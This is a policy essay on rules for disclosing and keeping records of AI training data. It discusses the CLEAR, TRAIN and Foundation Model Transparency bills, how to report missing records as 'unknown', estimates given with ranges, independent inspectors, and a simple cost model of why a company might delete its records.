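A workable rule could combine a short public summary with confidential records and make each company responsible for its own work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* similarly proposes dividing responsibility among developers, publishers, collecting societies, regulators and authors according to their capacity. The compiler of a web dataset can record page addresses, and a vendor can record who wrote the answers it sold. The developer can record which datasets it used and contractually require its suppliers to keep the other records.

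The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would apply this principle to companies that build on another company's model by having them link to the original model's disclosure and report their own significant changes. That would be a sensible way to divide the reporting for a company like Tern. But the bill exempts fully open-source models, so a company that builds on one may have no disclosure to link to.

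The same bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting only the operations that the company itself carried out, so a company never has to find out a supplier's total. But if a company used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve a model that someone else had trained with 9 × 10²⁵, neither would pass the threshold, although the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The bill partly makes up for this by also covering models with more than ten million monthly users and models that could pose serious risks.

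### Separating old data from new

The CLEAR Act would also apply to models released before it took effect. Their developers would have to file within 30 days of the Copyright Office issuing its rules. Like AB 2013, the act has no exception for lost records.

A fairer rule would depend on when the developer collected the data. Suppose full record-keeping became compulsory on 1 January 2028, and a developer released a model that June after training it on one crawl from 2019 and another from February 2028. The developer would need complete records for the 2028 crawl, but for the 2019 crawl it would report whatever records survived and explain what was missing.

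Two precautions would make this harder to abuse. Developers should have to keep their existing records, starting the day the law passes, or they could delete them before the deadline. They should also send a regulator the hashes of their old datasets on the start date. Without those hashes, a developer could pass off pages it copied in 2028 as part of its 2019 crawl.

### What an acceptable "unknown" contains

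A developer should be able to answer "unknown" only if it lacks the information and could not reasonably find it. It should then say what is missing, how much of the training data is affected, why the record is missing, and where it looked. For example:

> We do not know who wrote 200,000 commissioned answers that make up about 0.1% of the training text. We bought the answers in 2023 from a vendor that closed in 2025. We searched our contracts and delivery files and wrote to two former directors, who did not reply.

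This takes a few minutes to write if the developer has done the search. It gives an inspector something to check, and other developers that bought from the same vendor may recognise the case and supply the answer.

How much effort a developer must put into tracing data should depend on what is at stake. Spending months tracing 0.1% of the text would be wasteful if nobody had complained about it, but reasonable if the text was a collection of books that might be pirated. A developer that has the answer but wants to keep it secret should have to mark it "withheld" and give the legal ground. Otherwise developers could use "unknown" to avoid awkward questions, as some companies may have used "could not determine" under the conflict-minerals rule.

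### Allowing estimates with ranges

A developer with incomplete records can estimate a quantity and report the estimate with a range and the method it used. For example, it might report that between 7% and 10% of the web pages in its training data were written by AI, and name the detector it used.

A developer could make its range so wide that it was certain to be right. One remedy is to apply legal thresholds to the upper end of the range. Suppose a developer estimates that it used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a law applies above 10²⁶. If the true figure could be 40% higher, the upper end is 1.12 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. If good logs reduce the margin to 10%, the upper end is 8.8 × 10²⁵ and the law does not apply, so the developer has a reason to keep good logs.

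### Inspecting the files behind an answer

In September 2026 a federal judge in California doubted that Meta had identified all the magazines it used to train its AI. Meta had disclosed only nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge said the idea that it had used no others "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta's list may have been right, but the example shows that someone with access to the files may need to check even a specific answer.

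Some AI companies already let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

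It is unclear whether either arrangement covers training-data records. The four organisations mainly study what AI models can do, how they behave and how they work internally, so they may have little reason to look at vendor invoices. But the arrangements show that a frontier developer can give outsiders access without publishing everything they see.

When a developer answers "unknown", an inspector could check by looking for the missing record in storage inventories, deletion logs, invoices and old emails, and by interviewing the engineers who handled the data. The inspector could then publish a single line confirming or rejecting the developer's explanation. A law would have to guarantee access to these files and prevent the developer from choosing a lenient inspector.

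### When it pays to have no records

A company whose records might reveal unlawful copying gains financially by keeping them only if:

p · F > K + L

Here p is the chance that a regulator penalises the company for not having the records, F is the size of the penalty, K is the cost of keeping the records, and L is the extra legal liability those records are likely to create. The left side is the expected penalty for having no records, and the right side is the expected cost of having them.

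Suppose records cost $1 million to keep and would raise the chance of losing a $1.5 billion copyright case by ten percentage points. The added expected loss, L, is then $150 million, so keeping records has an expected cost of $151 million. The CLEAR Act's civil penalties could not exceed $2.5 million a year, so the company would save money by having no records even if it paid the maximum penalty for many years. The bill also allows courts to stop a developer from using a work until it files the missing notice, which could cost far more than the penalties. But once a writer has sued, the developer knows which work is in dispute and can file a notice for just that work.

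Legislators can change every term.

| Rule | Expected penalty | Cost of having records | Does keeping them pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine capped at $2.5 million, certain to apply | $2.5 million | $151 million | No |
| Fine of $300 million, 20% chance | $60 million | $151 million | No |
| The same fine, with inspections that raise the chance to 60% | $180 million | $151 million | Yes |
| The $300 million fine at 20%, with a safe harbour that cuts L by 90% | $60 million | $16 million | Yes |
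| The $300 million fine at 20%, with a presumption that cuts L to zero | $60 million | $1 million | Yes |

A fine of $300 million is 3% of a $10 billion turnover, the same percentage as the EU's maximum. These figures are illustrative, and the inequality leaves out several reasons to keep records. Records help engineers find faults, and a developer that licensed its data can use them to defend itself, which makes L negative. American courts can also punish a company for destroying evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. The inequality therefore matters most for companies that have something to hide and act before they should expect a lawsuit.

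A *safe harbour* protects a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions. For example, a developer that kept full records could be exempt from the additional damages that courts award for wilful copying, but would still have to pay writers for their losses. Developers might treat this as cheap permission to copy, so lawmakers could exclude material from known pirate sites from the safe harbour.

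A *rebuttable presumption*, like the one US customs applies to goods from Xinjiang, reduces L because deleting the records no longer improves the company's chances in court. The European Parliament wants one to apply whenever a developer has not "fully complied" with its transparency duties, with the developer paying the legal costs if it loses. That would be harsh on a company that had lost the records of 1% of its data, because writers whose work it had never used could sue, and the lost records might be the ones that would disprove their claims.

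The TRAIN Act's presumption is narrower. It applies only when a developer fails to comply with a subpoena, and it establishes only that the developer copied the work, so the developer could still argue that the copying was fair use. Because a subpoena normally covers only documents that a company has or controls, a developer that had deleted all its records could argue that it had complied without producing any.

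A better presumption would apply only to records that the law required the developer to keep when it collected the data. It would lapse if an inspector accepted the developer's explanation for the loss, such as a fire. This presumption would remove the benefit of deleting records without punishing companies for not making records that the law hadn't required.

### Small companies and open models

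Shen and colleagues warn against rules that burden small companies without changing what large ones do. The CLEAR Act has no size threshold, so a student who fine-tunes a model and wants to post it online would first have to file notices for any registered works in the data, then wait 30 days.

Under the more generous AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, the FTC would provide a template, a three-month grace period, and an official to advise small and new businesses. But the bill's thresholds apply to the model instead of the company. Read literally, the bill could cover a small company that offers a service built on a very popular model.

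Even a disclosure rule that took only an hour per model would take uploaders about 1,500 working years if it applied to all 2.75 million models that Lan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face. It would be more sensible for software to record a parent model's name and hash automatically when someone downloads that model. Tern would then need to add only a short description of its 40,000 letters.

Open-model developers who name their datasets also expose themselves to lawsuits that competitors with secret data can more easily avoid. Inspecting closed developers would reduce that disadvantage. Exempting open models is reasonable when the developer publishes its training data, since readers can then examine it. Publishing only the weights leaves the data as hidden as a closed developer's.

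### A possible set of duties

| Item | Who can know it | Feasible for old models? | Feasible for new models? | Suitable duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of public datasets | Provider | Usually | Yes | Publish the name, version and hash |
| Dataset licences | Compiler or vendor | Often, by hand | Yes for the label, not always for its accuracy | Publish the label and where the provider found it |
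| Websites crawled | Whoever ran the crawler | Only if the addresses survive | Yes | Publish the main domains; keep page addresses for inspectors |
| How the provider obtained its data | Provider and seller | Usually, from invoices | Yes | Publish the method; show inspectors the contracts |
| Authors of individual works | Authors and publishers | Rarely | Rarely | Search for a work when its owner asks |
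| Share of AI-written web text | No one exactly | As an estimate | As an estimate | Publish a range and the method |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Provider or vendor | Sometimes | Yes, if contracts require it | Publish the names or mark them "withheld" |
| Training compute | Provider | Usually, as an estimate | Yes | Give regulators a figure with a range |
| Energy used in training | Cloud company or building's owner | As an estimate | Yes, if someone meters it | Report a figure and how much of it was metered |
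| Origin of the chips | Chip maker and resellers | Rarely in full | Partly | Require sellers and cloud companies to keep serial numbers |
| Parent models | Provider or modifier | Usually | Yes | Publish the name, version and hash |

Rules on reporting the origin of chips belong in export law, because users learn nothing about a model from knowing where its chips came from. Chip sellers and cloud companies could report this information directly to the export authorities.

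If developers had to search for a work on request, the journalist would learn more than she could from any public summary. She would send the developer her article, and the developer would search its index and answer "found", "not found" or "records incomplete". If the answer was "records incomplete", she would at least know that the developer could not rule out having used her work. An inspector could repeat a sample of these searches.
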